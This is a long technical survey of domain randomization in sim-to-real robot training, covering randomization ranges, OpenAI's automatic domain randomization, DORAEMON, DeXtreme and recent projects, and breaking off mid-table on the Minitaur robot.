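# Domain randomization ranges as implicit specifications of invariance in sim-to-real training

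## How randomized simulation decides what a robot ignores

Domain randomization is a method for training robots in simulation so that what they learn carries over to real hardware. An engineer builds a simulator with adjustable settings, such as friction, mass, lighting and colour, and repeatedly randomizes their values during training. The robot practises in thousands or millions of slightly different worlds. Engineers hope that if those worlds differ enough, the real world will look to the robot like another variation.

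Roboticists have to choose how far each simulator setting may vary. A project can involve dozens of these ranges, each taking up a line or so in a configuration file. For example, objects may weigh between 0.1 and 0.5 kg, and the camera may tilt by up to five degrees. The ranges largely determine which differences between the simulator and the world the finished robot will ignore, which will make it somewhat less accurate, and which will make it fail. Roboticists do not agree on how to choose them.

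### Why engineers train robots in simulators

The controller of such a robot is a policy, a function (now usually a neural network) that turns the robot's observations into actions. Policies are often trained by reinforcement learning, in which the network tries actions, a reward measures how well they went, and an algorithm adjusts the network towards actions that receive higher rewards. Training can take millions of attempts, and the early ones are mostly random movements that could damage an expensive robot arm.

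The other common way to train a robot is to have it copy demonstrations, which also take a lot of time and equipment to collect. He and Xu (2026), in *What Transfers in Robot Learning?*, cite the robot model RT-1, whose roughly 130,000 demonstrations took 13 robots and 17 months to gather. Baik and Lee (2026), in *SimVLA*, generated about 200,000 episodes (2,778 hours) of household work in simulation, without a human operator steering the robot. A simulator can also stage the same slip 1,000 times, and a simulated fall breaks nothing, as *Physical AI* (2026), a monograph from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, points out.

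Every simulator gets something wrong, such as the play in real gears, the way parts bend and wear, or the blur in camera images. Roboticists use the term "reality gap" for the differences between simulation and reality that make a policy trained in one fail in the other. Learning tends to make the gap worse, because trial and error finds whatever earns reward, including ways to exploit the simulator's mistakes. *Physical AI* describes policies that rely on objects passing slightly through each other, or on contacts that stick when they should slide. Such a strategy can score very well in training even if it is physically impossible.

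One remedy is system identification, which means measuring the real robot and setting the simulator's parameters to match. This is slow and error-prone, and it cannot help with an effect that the simulator has no parameter for. Domain randomization instead assumes that any single setting will be inaccurate and trains one policy across a range of settings, so that training no longer favors a trick that works in only one of them.

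### The procedure and what it optimises

Mehta, Diaz and colleagues (2019), in *Active Domain Randomization*, give the standard definition, which comes down to five steps.

1. The designer picks the simulator parameters to vary. A simulator parameter is any number the simulator lets the designer set.
2. For each parameter the designer sets a range, in the simplest case a lower and an upper bound.
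3. At the start of each episode (one attempt at the task) the computer draws a value for every parameter, uniformly from its range, and builds a world with those values.
4. The policy attempts the task in that world, and the learning algorithm updates the policy from the reward.
5. Steps 3 and 4 repeat until training ends. The engineers then put the policy on the real robot. If they do no further training there, they call it zero-shot transfer.

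Designers also use bell curves and lists of discrete options, and "range" here covers those as well.

The mathematics is short. Write ξ for the full set of drawn values, p for the distribution that the ranges define, and R(π, ξ) for the total reward that policy π collects on average in the world ξ. Training searches for the policy that maximises

J(π) = E[R(π, ξ)], with ξ drawn from p.

Peng, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2017), in *Sim-to-Real Transfer of Robotic Control with Dynamics Randomization*, use this objective with physical parameters in the role of ξ. (Baik and Lee's model copies the trajectories of a motion planner, so in their case the average runs over copying errors instead of rewards. The ranges play the same part.)

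The formula is an average, so a policy may do terribly on rare combinations of parameter values within the ranges if that improves its performance enough elsewhere. The formula also doesn't include the real robot. Any information about reality has to enter training through the simulator and through p, which is the designer's guess.

How often the simulator redraws a value also matters, because a policy could in principle work out a friction value that holds for a whole episode, but not noise that changes at every step. *MuJoCo-Drones-Gym* (Tayal, 2026), a simulator for small quadcopters, redraws physical parameters at every reset and holds them fixed until the next one. *Domain randomization*, part of the documentation for the simulator Genesis World, recommends setting the body's physics once for a whole training run, with a different body in each of many parallel copies, and redrawing only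 commands and starting positions each episode. Peng and colleagues held masses and friction fixed within an episode but redrew the sensor noise and the time between actions at every step.

### What the robot sees, how the world moves, what counts as success

Colour and friction are each specified in the file as a pair of numbers, but they affect different parts of the simulation. *Physical AI* distinguishes observation parameters from dynamics parameters. Observation parameters, such as lighting, colours, camera position and sensor noise, change what the sensors report without changing how things move. Dynamics parameters, such as mass and friction, change what happens after the same action. A simulator also needs a set of starting states and tasks, and a test of whether an episode succeeded. The monograph divides the reality gap into the same categories, since a simulator can be inaccurate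 in any of them. A test that counts a plug as seated when it is merely touching the socket is therefore also a reality gap, and varying the friction will not fix it.

Randomization normally excludes the criterion for success. Mehta and colleagues allow the method to vary almost any element of the task except the reward. Many projects do vary the goal, but they then give it to the policy as an input. Peng and colleagues trained a robot arm to push a puck to a target on a table. Each episode randomized both the target and 95 dynamics parameters, but of these the network could see only the target. If the target had also been hidden, the robot could at best have aimed at a useless compromise between all possible targets.

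### Tobin and the visual version

Randomizing what the robot sees became prominent with Tobin, Fong and colleagues' *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks* (2017). Nick Jakobi had worked on a related idea with evolved robot controllers in the 1990s, and Fereshteh Sadeghi and Sergey Levine had already flown a real quadcopter on a policy trained in varied simulated corridors. Sadeghi and Levine took their surfaces from about 200 prepared materials, most of them realistic. Tobin and colleagues gave up on realism and rendered everything in random flat colours, gradients and checkerboards. They wrote that with enough variability the real world may appear to the model as "just another variation".

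"Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks from Simulation to the Real World" describes a network trained to find an object on a table from a single camera image. The network was only a detector, so ordinary planning software moved the arm. For each training image, the simulator randomized the textures of the table, floor, robot and objects, the number and position of the lights, and the shape and number of distracting objects, from none to ten. It also placed the camera at random within a box of 10 by 5 by 10 cm. On 480 real webcam images of eight geometric shapes, the detectors' average error was about 1.5 cm, against 0.3 to 0.5 cm on simulated images, so some of the gap between simulation and reality remained. The detectors were still accurate enough for a real robot to pick up the right object in 38 of 40 attempts in clutter.

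Their follow-up tests are more informative than the headline number because they removed parts of the randomization one at a time. A detector trained with distractors located a lone object with an error of 1.3 cm and an object among clutter with an error of 1.8 cm. Without distractors in training, the error was 1.5 cm for the lone object but 7.2 cm in clutter. The detector had learned to ignore other objects because each training scene included a random number of distractors, from zero to ten, not because anyone had explicitly specified it. Performance also dropped significantly with fewer than 1,000 different texturings of the scene, but adding random noise to the images made almost no difference to accuracy.

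The target's colour was random in every image, so the detector had to identify the target by its shape and size. It could still find the target next to another object of the same colour. The table's height stayed fixed to simplify the geometry, so training did not prepare the detector for a taller table.

### Ranges from 2026

The table gives examples from two current systems. Baik and Lee trained the household robot entirely in simulation and then ran it in real kitchens. The drone figures are Tayal's recommendations for the Crazyflie, a 27-gram quadcopter.

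| Parameter | Range in training | What it changes | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object colour (red, green, blue, each on a scale of 0 to 1) | 0 to 1 | What the robot sees | Baik and Lee |
| Robot colour (same scale) | 0 to 0.1 | What the robot sees | Baik and Lee |
| Light intensity | about 0.35 to 2.8 times the standard value | What the robot sees | Baik and Lee |
| Camera angle | up to 5° either way | What the robot sees | Baik and Lee |
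| Object mass | 0.1 to 0.5 kg | How the world moves | Baik and Lee |
| Object friction (static) | 0.2 to 0.6 | How the world moves | Baik and Lee |
| Drone mass | 0.8 to 1.2 times nominal | How the world moves | Tayal |
| Thrust | 0.85 to 1.15 times nominal | How the world moves | Tayal |
| Air drag | 0.7 to 1.3 times nominal | How the world moves | Tayal |
| Motor lag | 5 to 50 ms | How the world moves | Tayal |
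| Delay before a command takes effect | 0 to 50 ms | How the world moves | Tayal |
| Gravity | 0.98 to 1.02 times nominal | How the world moves | Tayal |

In the first two rows, an object can be any colour, while the robot's own body is always nearly black. A policy that relied on an object's colour would therefore do badly in training, but one that treated dark shapes near the camera as its own arms would not be penalized for it. Keeping the robot nearly black may be harmless, since robots are seldom repainted, but it is still an assumption about the world that readers have to infer from the numbers.

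The mass range is similar. A full one-litre bottle of water weighs about a kilogram, twice the upper limit. The gravity range is harder to explain. Gravity on the Earth's surface varies by about half a percent from the equator to the poles, so a range of two percent either way includes values no drone will encounter there. The extra width presumably stands in for other errors, though Tayal gives no separate reason for it.

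The ranges for different factors also combine. At nominal settings, the Crazyflie's motors can lift 2.25 times its weight. High mass and weak thrust lower that ratio to about 1.6, while low mass and strong thrust raise it to about 3.2. If the simulator samples mass and thrust independently, the policy has to fly drones across this whole range, including combinations that may never occur in a manufactured drone.

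### One push of a puck

A small example shows how a randomization range affects behaviour. A robot has to make a puck slide exactly 1 m with one push. A puck that starts at speed v travels v²/(2gμ) before it stops, where g is gravity and μ is the friction coefficient. The robot controls u = v²/(2g), and the puck stops after u/μ metres. If the robot knew that μ was 0.3, it would choose u = 0.3 and the puck would stop at 1 m every time.

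Suppose it does not know. In training, μ comes uniformly from a range [a, b], the robot cannot see the value, and the penalty is the squared distance from the 1 m mark. The expected penalty is

E[(u/μ − 1)²] = u²·E[1/μ²] − 2u·E[1/μ] + 1,

and it is smallest at u = E[1/μ] / E[1/μ²]. For a uniform range, E[1/μ] is ln(b/a)/(b − a) and E[1/μ²] is 1/(ab), which gives

u = ab·ln(b/a)/(b − a).

No learning algorithm can do better than this push under these conditions. The results below cover two ranges with the same midpoint of 0.3 and the case of known friction.

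| Friction in training | Best push u | Root-mean-square error over the range | Stops at, if μ is really 0.3 | Stops at, lowest μ in range | Stops at, highest μ in range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known to be 0.3 | 0.300 | 0 | 1.00 m | – | – |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 0.277 | 0.20 m | 0.92 m | 1.39 m | 0.69 m |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 0.201 | 0.44 m | 0.67 m | 2.01 m | 0.40 m |

The wider range more than doubles the typical error. It also makes the push softer, because the puck slides so far on slippery surfaces that the penalty for overshooting there outweighs the penalty for falling short on rough ones. On a table with μ at 0.3, the middle of the expected range, the robot trained on the wide range leaves the puck a third of a metre short. It pushes exactly as hard as an engineer would who knew the friction to be 0.20, a value that nobody chose directly but that resulted from setting the range's limits at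 0.1 and 0.5.

In *DROPO*, Tiboni, Arndt and Kyrki (2022) tested a closely related task on a real robot arm, which had to hit an ice hockey puck across a whiteboard so that it stopped at a given target. They observe that, because the arm gets no feedback after choosing its swing, the best policy picks the swing that minimizes the puck's expected final distance from the target under the training distribution. Distributions fitted to a few recorded hits clearly outperformed plain uniform ranges.

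### Ignore, tolerate, identify

Now let the computer also vary the puck's colour. The formula u/μ has no colour in it. The best push for a red puck is the best push for a blue one, and the designer can make the colour range as wide as the spectrum without adding a millimetre to the achievable error. The robot can ignore colour: it acts the same whatever the colour is, at no loss. (Training may still take longer. Tobin and colleagues needed those 1,000 texturings. The policy at the end of it gives nothing up.)

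With one push and no way to sense the friction coefficient μ, the robot again acts the same whatever the value is, but now this causes an error of 0.20 m or 0.44 m. A robot tolerates a parameter when it acts the same despite such an error.

Both cases show invariance, meaning that the policy's behaviour does not change when the variable changes. An observer who watched only the robot's arm could not tell them apart. They differ because the right action in this task depends on friction but not on colour, which makes friction a task variable and colour a nuisance variable.

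A third response is possible if the robot may push more than once. It starts with a test push of u = 0.1 and watches the puck stop after 0.33 m, so friction must be 0.1/0.33, or 0.3. The puck has 0.67 m left to go, so the robot makes a second push of 0.3 × 0.67 = 0.2, and the puck stops on the mark. Identifying a parameter means working out its value in this way and acting on it. With exact measurements, the error is zero for both the narrow and the wide range, so widening the range no longer increases the error as it does in the table above.

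A policy needs memory to identify properties such as friction. A memoryless policy sees only the current observation, and a resting puck looks the same on any surface. A history-dependent policy can also use earlier observations and actions, including how far the last push moved the puck. Peng and colleagues gave their network a memory for this purpose. Their ranges would have been hard to handle without one, because the puck's friction coefficient varied by a factor of fifty, from 0.1 to 5.

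### In what sense a range is a specification

In engineering, a specification states the conditions a system must work in and what it must do in them. Randomization ranges supply much of the first part. They determine which simulated worlds the robot trains in and how much weight each gets. A parameter the designer leaves fixed, like Tobin's table height, effectively has a range of zero width. Widening the friction range from [0.2, 0.4] to [0.1, 0.5] changes how the robot pushes, even if the reward, network and learning algorithm stay the same. Because the ranges have this much control over the robot's behaviour, they function as a specification, whether or not anyone calls them one.

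A randomization range only implicitly specifies what a robot should ignore, so it leaves out a good deal. The line "friction: 0.1 to 0.5" does not show whether the designer wants the robot to tolerate friction or to identify it. That depends on whether the network has a memory and whether the task leaves time for a test push, which are both decided elsewhere in the code. The line also sets no standard of performance. The best possible robot for the whole range can still send the puck a metre too far when friction is lowest. Nor does the line show whether the designer chose the range to reflect real variation, such as the different colours of kitchens, to cover for their own ignorance, or to compensate for a fault in the simulator.

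Designers seldom record why they chose particular ranges. Tayal describes the drone ranges as values "found to work well in practice", and He and Xu conclude from their survey that ranges "stay largely empirical". Some designers automate part of the choice. OpenAI's automatic domain randomization, introduced in 2019, widens each range as the policy learns to perform well at its limits. More often, people adjust the ranges by hand. Baik and Lee list around forty randomized quantities but acknowledge that they did not isolate what each contributes, so no one can tell which ones the robot's success in real kitchens depended on. When transfer fails, according to Mehta and colleagues, designers adjust the ranges by trial and error, with no clear way to find out what went wrong.

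## The case for ranges as wide as the policy can master

Designers could avoid some of this trial and error by making every range as wide as the policy can handle. OpenAI's robotics team took the idea furthest, with a robot hand that learned in simulation to solve a Rubik's cube. Their main hypothesis in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz et al., 2019) was that "training on a maximally diverse distribution over environments leads to transfer".

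The argument for wide ranges rests on a neural network's limited capacity. A policy trained in a handful of simulated worlds can learn a separate trick for each. With enough different worlds, it can't store all the tricks, so it does best by learning a general procedure of moving the object, observing how it responds, and adjusting. The policy would use the same procedure on the real robot, so an exact match between simulation and reality would matter less. Akkaya and colleagues call this emergent meta-learning, because the policy learns how to learn about a new world without being directly rewarded for it. This requires a policy with memory, and when they probed that memory, they could usually tell whether the cube was larger or smaller than average.

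Very wide ranges are therefore a bet that real tasks, like the puck task with two pushes, leave room for a test push.

### The 2018 hand and its hand-set ranges

The cube project grew out of an earlier one. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation*, trained a five-fingered robot hand, the Shadow Dexterous Hand, to turn a block on its palm to a requested orientation. Each time the hand succeeded, it got a new target. The score was the number of successes in a row before the hand dropped the block or spent 80 seconds on one target, up to a maximum of 50.

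The team chose the ranges by hand and centred many of them on values measured from the real robot. Masses varied from 0.5 to 1.5 times the standard value, surface friction from 0.7 to 1.3 times, and joint damping from 0.3 to 3 times. The block's dimensions varied by only 5% either way. The team also added effects the simulator lacked, such as play in the motors, delayed commands, tracking markers that briefly froze, and small random forces on the block.

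To test which randomizations mattered, they trained five policies, one with all of them and four with some or all removed. Each policy had ten trials on the same robot, interleaved in case the hand changed over time. The median trial reached 13 successes with everything randomized, 2 without the physical ranges, 2 without the added effects, and 0 with no randomization. Leaving out the sensor noise had a less certain effect (a median of 8.5), probably because the motion-capture system tracked the block very precisely. When the block was tracked by cameras, whose errors were more like the simulated noise, leaving out the noise cut the median from 11.5 to 3.5.

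This is good evidence that randomizing beats not randomizing, but little evidence about how wide the ranges should be, since the experiment compared randomization only with no randomization. A failed side experiment suggests how leaving out a range can hurt. The team also tried a ball but never got more than a few rotations in a row, and they wrote that this may have been because they had not randomized any of the parameters that govern rolling.

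Randomization increased the simulated practice needed to learn to turn the block from about 3 years to about 100, and the computing time from 1.5 hours to 50. People also had to find the ranges by changing them, retraining and trying the result on the robot, which Akkaya and colleagues say took months for the 2018 results.

### How ADR widens a range

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) replaces that loop with a rule. For the policy that controls the hand, it works as follows.

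1. Every range starts with zero width, at the value calibrated to the real robot, so training begins in a single world.
2. In about half of the episodes, the algorithm runs an edge test. It picks one parameter at random and one end of that parameter's range by the toss of a coin, fixes the parameter at exactly that end, and draws all the others from their current ranges. It then records how many successes the policy achieves.
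3. In the remaining episodes, the algorithm draws every parameter from its range as usual. The policy learns from both kinds of episode.
4. Once an edge has 240 results, the algorithm averages them and clears the record.
5. If the average is 20 successes or more, the edge moves outward by 0.02. If it is 10 or fewer, the edge moves inward by 0.02. In between, it stays where it is.

The step of 0.02 applies to an internal setting, λ, which the program converts into a physical value. For cube size, the program multiplies the standard size by e^(0.15λ), so a λ of 1 makes the cube 16% larger. Reaching that setting takes 50 steps of 240 results each, so extending one end of one range that far requires at least 12,000 edge tests.

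ADR defines "as wide as the policy can master" as an average of 20 successes with one parameter at its limit and the rest at random. People still choose the 20, the step size and the list of parameters. The rule never tests the corners, where several parameters are extreme at once. With 20 parameters, there are 40 limits but over a million corners. Handa, Allshire and colleagues (2022), who built a version of the block-turning system at NVIDIA, warn in *DeXtreme* that ADR's outcome can depend on the order in which the ranges grow. It may improve the policy's handling of one parameter at the expense of another.

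By the end of training on the block, gravity ranged from 6 to 14 m/s², and the block's mass ranged from 23 to 179 grams, with an average of 78. Gravity on the real hand will always be about 9.8 m/s². A range found by ADR therefore reflects what the policy can handle and is a poor forecast of working conditions.

ADR cannot widen a range for an effect the simulator leaves out. To cover such effects, Akkaya and colleagues used a second, untrained neural network to perturb the hand's commands and push on the cube, giving it new random weights in every episode. They had also tried networks trained to make the policy fail, but the random ones gave better transfer between simulations. Their explanation was that "diversity is what ultimately aids in transfer".

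### Nats per dimension

To track how far the ranges have grown, Akkaya and colleagues use entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. For d parameters with lower limits φᴸ and upper limits φᴴ, it is

H = (1/d) · Σ log(φᵢᴴ − φᵢᴸ).

This is the average natural logarithm of the widths, in nats per dimension because the sum is divided by d. A range of width 1 contributes zero, and a narrower one contributes a negative number. Doubling the width of every range adds 0.69 to H. Raising e to the power of H gives a typical width, so −0.348 corresponds to 0.71 and 0.393 to 1.48, about twice as wide.

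The measure depends on the units. Expressing a delay in milliseconds instead of seconds multiplies the width of its range by 1,000 and adds 6.9 to its term, although the simulator is unchanged. Handa and colleagues add that the measure does not account for how hard each parameter makes the task. It is useful mainly for comparing runs that use the same parameters and units.

### The block: equal time, different ranges

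Akkaya and colleagues then used the real hand to test policies trained with ranges of different widths, again with ten trials each. The simulation column shows the same policies' results in 500 simulated trials that used the hand-set ranges from 2018.

| Training | Training time | Nats per dimension | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
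| Hand-set ranges | 13.8 days | −0.348 (upper bound) | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1 |
| ADR, small | 0.6 days | −0.881 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| ADR, medium | 4.4 days | −0.135 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2 |
| ADR, large | 13.8 days | 0.126 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| ADR, XL | far longer, more computers | 0.305 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| ADR, XXL | far longer, more computers | 0.393 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42 |

The fair comparison is between the policy trained with hand-set ranges and the one from the large ADR run, because both used the same network, settings, computing power and training time. The hand-set policy was slightly better in simulation, but the ADR policy achieved five times as many successes on the real hand. The best trial with hand-set ranges reached 11 successes, which six of the ten ADR trials matched or beat. Even with so few trials, a gap this large would occur by chance less than 1% of the time if the two policies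 were equally good.

However, the team had rebuilt parts of the robot hand and the simulator since 2018 without retuning the hand-set ranges. In 2018, on the hardware they were tuned for, the same ranges gave a mean of 18.8 successes, more than either the large or the XL run. The experiment shows that ADR can spare engineers a round of tuning when the hardware changes, but not that very wide ranges beat well-chosen ones.

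The rest of the table cannot isolate the effect of width either. The small, medium and large policies are snapshots of a single run, so the wider ones had also trained for longer. The XL and XXL policies came from larger runs that lasted months. Separating the effect of width from that of training time would require a policy trained for equally long on narrower ranges and tested on the real hand, and the table has no such policy.

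Ten trials per policy also make the rows further down the table hard to compare. The means of the large and XL runs differ by less than their standard errors of 3.6 and 4.0. The XXL policy hit the cap of 50 in four trials and ended four others at 13 or below. Each row's ten trials test only one trained network. Handa and colleagues found that policies trained on the same ranges with different random seeds performed quite differently on their real robot hand, and more trials of a single network would not reveal that. The field has been slow to deal with these problems. He and Xu graded one transfer claim from each of 185 robot-learning papers. They found that only 15 claims had both a controlled comparison and a measure of spread, and they identified no independent replication.

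### The Rubik's cube

For the cube, a standard program computed the moves, and the hand carried them out by turning the top face or flipping the whole cube. In the tests, the hand started with a solved cube and applied a fixed scramble, which is as hard as solving a scrambled one. The full scramble took 43 successful turns and flips, and half of it took 22. Cameras tracked the cube's position, and in most tests sensors inside the cube measured the angles of its faces.

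With those sensors, the XXL policy completed half the scramble in six of ten trials and the full scramble in two. A third trial stopped at 42, one short of the full scramble. Using cameras alone, the policy completed half the scramble in two trials and the full scramble in none.

At equal training time, the results for the cube are much less impressive than those for the block. After two weeks, the policy with hand-set ranges averaged 1.8 successes and the ADR policy averaged 3.8, and neither completed half a scramble in any trial. Every solved cube came from runs that lasted months and totaled roughly 13,000 years of simulated practice. During those months, the team also improved the simulator, the ADR algorithm and the network.

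The two longest runs give another reason to doubt that width explains everything. Their entropies were 0.467 and 0.479 nats per dimension, so their typical widths differed by about 1%, yet the mean number of successes rose from 17.8 to 26.8. Either the longer training and the other improvements caused the increase, or ten trials were too few to tell the policies apart.

### A carefully measured hand

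The team randomized widely around an accurate model. Before the cube experiments, they recorded how the real hand's joints moved in response to a series of commands and adjusted the simulated hand until its joints moved nearly the same way. They also added tendons and pulleys to the simulation, because two joints in each finger are coupled and the old model bent them in the wrong proportion.

In ten trials each on a simplified cube, a policy trained on the old model averaged 4.8 face rotations on the real hand, and one trained on the new model averaged 14.3. Better measurement thus tripled the score. ADR brought an improvement of the same order on the block, though the two tasks differ too much for a direct comparison.

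OpenAI took much less care over the cube, matching it only roughly and relying on ADR to cover the remaining differences. That part of the project supports the case for wide ranges, but the results don't show that wide ranges make measurement unnecessary. ADR started from the calibrated hand, and the threefold gain suggests that the same ranges around a poor model would have achieved less.

### Width in the camera system

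The network that located the cube in camera images gives the clearest evidence that some randomization is essential. Trained with hand-set ranges for lighting, colours, camera position and other properties, it had an average error of 7.81° in the cube's orientation on real images. The version trained without randomization had an average error of 128.83°, which is no better than guessing, since two random orientations differ by about 126° on average. In simulation, that version was the more accurate one, with an error of 3.95° against 6.52°.

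ADR improved the estimates from camera images only a little. With about 75 hours of training for each version, it reduced the orientation error on real images from 7.81° with hand-set ranges to 7.48°, and the error in the angle of the top face from 15.9° to 13.8°. On the simpler block, the orientation error fell from 5.19° to 5.09°. For the cameras, nearly all the benefit came from having reasonable ranges, whether people or ADR set them.

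### Why the ranges grow

Akkaya and colleagues found that, on the block task, growing the ranges during training produced a good policy much sooner than fixing them from the start. For the fixed ranges, they took those that ADR had reached at four points (small, medium, large and XL) and trained new policies on each set. The wider the fixed ranges, the longer training took. They trained and tested the policies only in simulation, using the hand-set ranges for the test, so the result shows that growing the ranges speeds up learning but not that it improves transfer to a real robot.

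The likely explanation is that an untrained policy hardly ever succeeds in very difficult simulated environments, so it gets almost no reward to learn from. Akkaya and colleagues suspected that a policy would never learn if the ranges were wide enough. A later experiment with a real robot arm supports this.

Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023), in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization*, turn the idea of maximum width into a constrained optimization problem. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for

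max H(ν) subject to G(π, ν) ≥ α.

Here ν is the distribution of the simulator parameters, H(ν) is its entropy, and G(π, ν) is the probability that policy π succeeds in a world drawn from ν. The designer must define success and choose the required success rate α, which is 0.5 in DORAEMON. For independent uniform ranges, H(ν) is the sum of the log widths, so DORAEMON and ADR are designed to increase the same quantity.

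ADR and DORAEMON use different tests for when to widen the ranges. DORAEMON uses the results of ordinary training episodes to predict the policy's success rate under a new distribution. An episode counts double if the new distribution would draw its parameter values twice as often. Among distributions close to the current one, DORAEMON selects the widest with a predicted success rate of at least 50%. If the policy's success rate has fallen below 50%, it first searches nearby distributions for the one with the highest success rate, which lets the ranges shrink again. DORAEMON can therefore use each episode to adjust every range at once, whereas ADR uses each edge test to adjust one end of one range.

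A cart on a slope illustrates what the 50% means. If the cart's motor can push with half the cart's weight, it can hold its place on slopes of up to 30°. If training drew angles evenly from -60° to 60°, a policy that mastered every feasible slope would still succeed only 50% of the time, and half of its training would be on slopes where no controller could hold the cart. In their version of this problem, Tiboni and colleagues found that the policies learned the whole feasible range whichever success rate they chose. On two of six standard simulated tasks, though, performance fell as training went on, probably because the impossible settings disrupted learning, and they kept the best policy from earlier in the run.

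In the real-world test, a seven-joint arm pushed a box with an unknown centre of mass. The simulator varied 17 parameters, and a push succeeded if the box ended within 3 cm of the target. LSDR, in the table below, is an earlier method that adapts a bell-shaped distribution to a reference range the designer supplies.

| Training ranges | Success in simulation, widest ranges | Success on the real arm |
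|---|---|---|
| None | 15% | 4 of 30 |
| Fixed at full width | 0.02% | 0 of 30 |
| ADR | 30% | 8 of 30 |
| LSDR | 38% | 14 of 30 |
| DORAEMON | 67% | 18 of 30 |

Fixed ranges at full width were worse than no randomization, and all ten policies trained that way failed to learn anything useful. Wide ranges helped only when they grew during training. DORAEMON's lead over ADR is fairly convincing, though its lead over LSDR could be chance. Tiboni and colleagues think ADR did poorly because its ranges grew too slowly to cover enough variation. If so, ADR needs a lot of training before it helps, which would fit OpenAI's experience with the cube.

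### DeXtreme

NVIDIA's DeXtreme showed that ADR does not require OpenAI's budget. Handa and colleagues used three ordinary cameras, eight GPUs and a four-fingered hand that cost about a tenth as much as OpenAI's, and they trained their best policies in two and a half days. Their version of ADR starts from modest ranges instead of a single point, devotes 40% of the simulated hands to edge tests, and lets the designer choose a separate step size for each parameter. The figures below are multiples of the standard value, except for the two delays.

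| Parameter | Starting range | Range after ADR |
|---|---|---|
| Block friction | 0.3 to 0.9 | 0.01 to 1.60 |
| Hand friction | 0.8 to 1.2 | 0.54 to 1.58 |
| Joint stiffness | 0.3 to 3.0 | 0.3 to 3.52 |
| Block mass | 0.4 to 1.6 | 0.4 to 1.6 |
| Chance per step that the block's position arrives late | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.47 |
| Chance per step that a command arrives late | 0 to 0.05 | 0 to 0.31 |

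The policy learned to handle a block with almost no friction and a camera system that was late nearly half the time. The mass range stayed the same because the simulator's software could not change masses during a run. Someone who saw only the final ranges might mistake this software limit for a sign that the policy was much more sensitive to mass than to friction.

Handa and colleagues ran ten trials on each of three days, which is a better test than ten trials on a single day. Over the 30 trials, the ADR policy averaged 25 successes per trial and the policy with hand-tuned ranges averaged 12. The medians were closer, at 17 and 10, because a few very long runs, including one of 112 successes, raised the ADR average. The hand-tuned policy often got stuck with the block in an awkward position from which the ADR policy could recover. Training time again differed, at about 34 hours for the hand-tuned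 policy and 60 for the ADR policy. But more time might not have helped the hand-tuned policy much, because its training had already levelled off.

The wide ranges also changed how the hand moved. Although the ADR policies performed better overall, they were slightly less smooth than the hand-tuned policy. They also tended to cage the block with their fingers, which hid its markings from the cameras and made the position estimates unreliable.

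### Growing ranges in 2025 and 2026

ADR is still in use. *EigenDEXplore* (2026), which uses human hand postures to guide a robot hand's exploration, trains on the DeXtreme task with ADR and compares methods at the same level of randomization, −0.5 nats per dimension. More often, recent hand and humanoid projects fix the physical ranges and make something else harder as training proceeds. *Scaling Behavior Foundation Model for Humanoid Robots* (2026) keeps the static friction range at 0.3 to 1.6 throughout. In *Scaffolding Dexterous Manipulation with Vision-Language Models* (2025), each simulated copy of the hand draws its joint stiffness and damping once, from 0.3 to 3 times the default, and keeps them throughout training. *Push the Limit* (2026) also fixes the physical ranges for its sprinting humanoid but makes the terrain harder, while *From Language to Locomotion* (2025) gradually reduces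 how far the robot may stray from the motion it is copying.

The ranges that do grow tend to cover delays and disturbances. In *Multi-Gait Learning for Humanoid Robots Using Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the minimum delay before a command takes effect rises from 2 to 5 time steps. In *Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (2026), the simulator occasionally freezes the commands to three joints of a hand, at first for one step and later for up to ten. Freezing the commands improved transfer more than anything else the team tried. In *HuMBLE* (2026), a humanoid trains on flat ground for the first half of its main training phase and on uneven ground only afterwards, so that the bumps do not spoil its movement style.

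These ranges grow on a schedule up to a limit that a person chose, regardless of how well the policy performs. *Ego2Real* (2026) is slightly closer to ADR. It starts random pushes only once a pair of robot hands is accurate enough, but then strengthens them at a fixed rate up to a set limit. *LocoWM* (2026) is the closest to ADR. It expands the range of walking speeds as the robot improves and draws 30% of the commands from the newly added edge. But the robot is told which speed to aim for, so it doesn't have to ignore or infer anything in this range. All these projects borrow OpenAI's finding that widening ranges gradually makes learning easier, but they are not evidence for the stronger claim that ranges should be as wide as possible.

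However, in *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2026), a humanoid trained on medium ranges followed its commanded forward speed more accurately than one trained on wide ranges. The error was 0.20 m/s for medium ranges, 0.27 for wide ones and 0.35 for narrow ones. Many teams have not looked for the best width. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that its ranges "were not extensively tuned" and leaves to future work whether they should be narrower or wider.

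## The case for measuring the robot first and randomizing only what stays uncertain

Engineers can also choose a range based on how uncertain they still are about the robot. If they have weighed a leg to within 2%, its mass should vary by about 2% in training. Each new measurement should narrow a range, and a quantity they are certain of needs no range.

On this view, a range is a belief about one robot, whereas in the case for wide ranges it was a demand for generality. The range of gravity that OpenAI's algorithm reached would be absurd as a belief. A range can also be wrong because it excludes the real robot's friction, which means someone has misjudged the robot, or because it is much too wide, in which case the policy loses some performance from being trained for robots that do not exist.

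### Three four-legged robots

In *Sim-to-Real*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained Minitaur, a four-legged robot with eight motors, to gallop and trot. They first used an unmodified physics simulator, where the simulated robot learned only a slow walk and the real one fell over immediately.

The team then took a Minitaur apart, measured and weighed the pieces, and corrected two faults in the simulator: its motor model and its lack of sensor delay. The simulator's built-in motors stayed stable at settings that made real motors oscillate, so the team replaced them with the standard equations for an electric motor. The real robot still sank to the ground because a real motor's torque levels off as the current rises, so they added a curve to model this. The simulated sensors also reported every movement instantly. To measure the real delay, the team sent a motor a brief pulse and timed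 how long the report of its movement took to come back. The report took 3 ms to reach the motor's own controller and typically 15 to 19 ms to reach the computer that ran the policy.

Only then did they set the ranges, and unusually, they explained most of them.

| Parameter | Range | What the team knew |
|---|---|---|
| Mass | 80 to 120% | They had weighed the parts |
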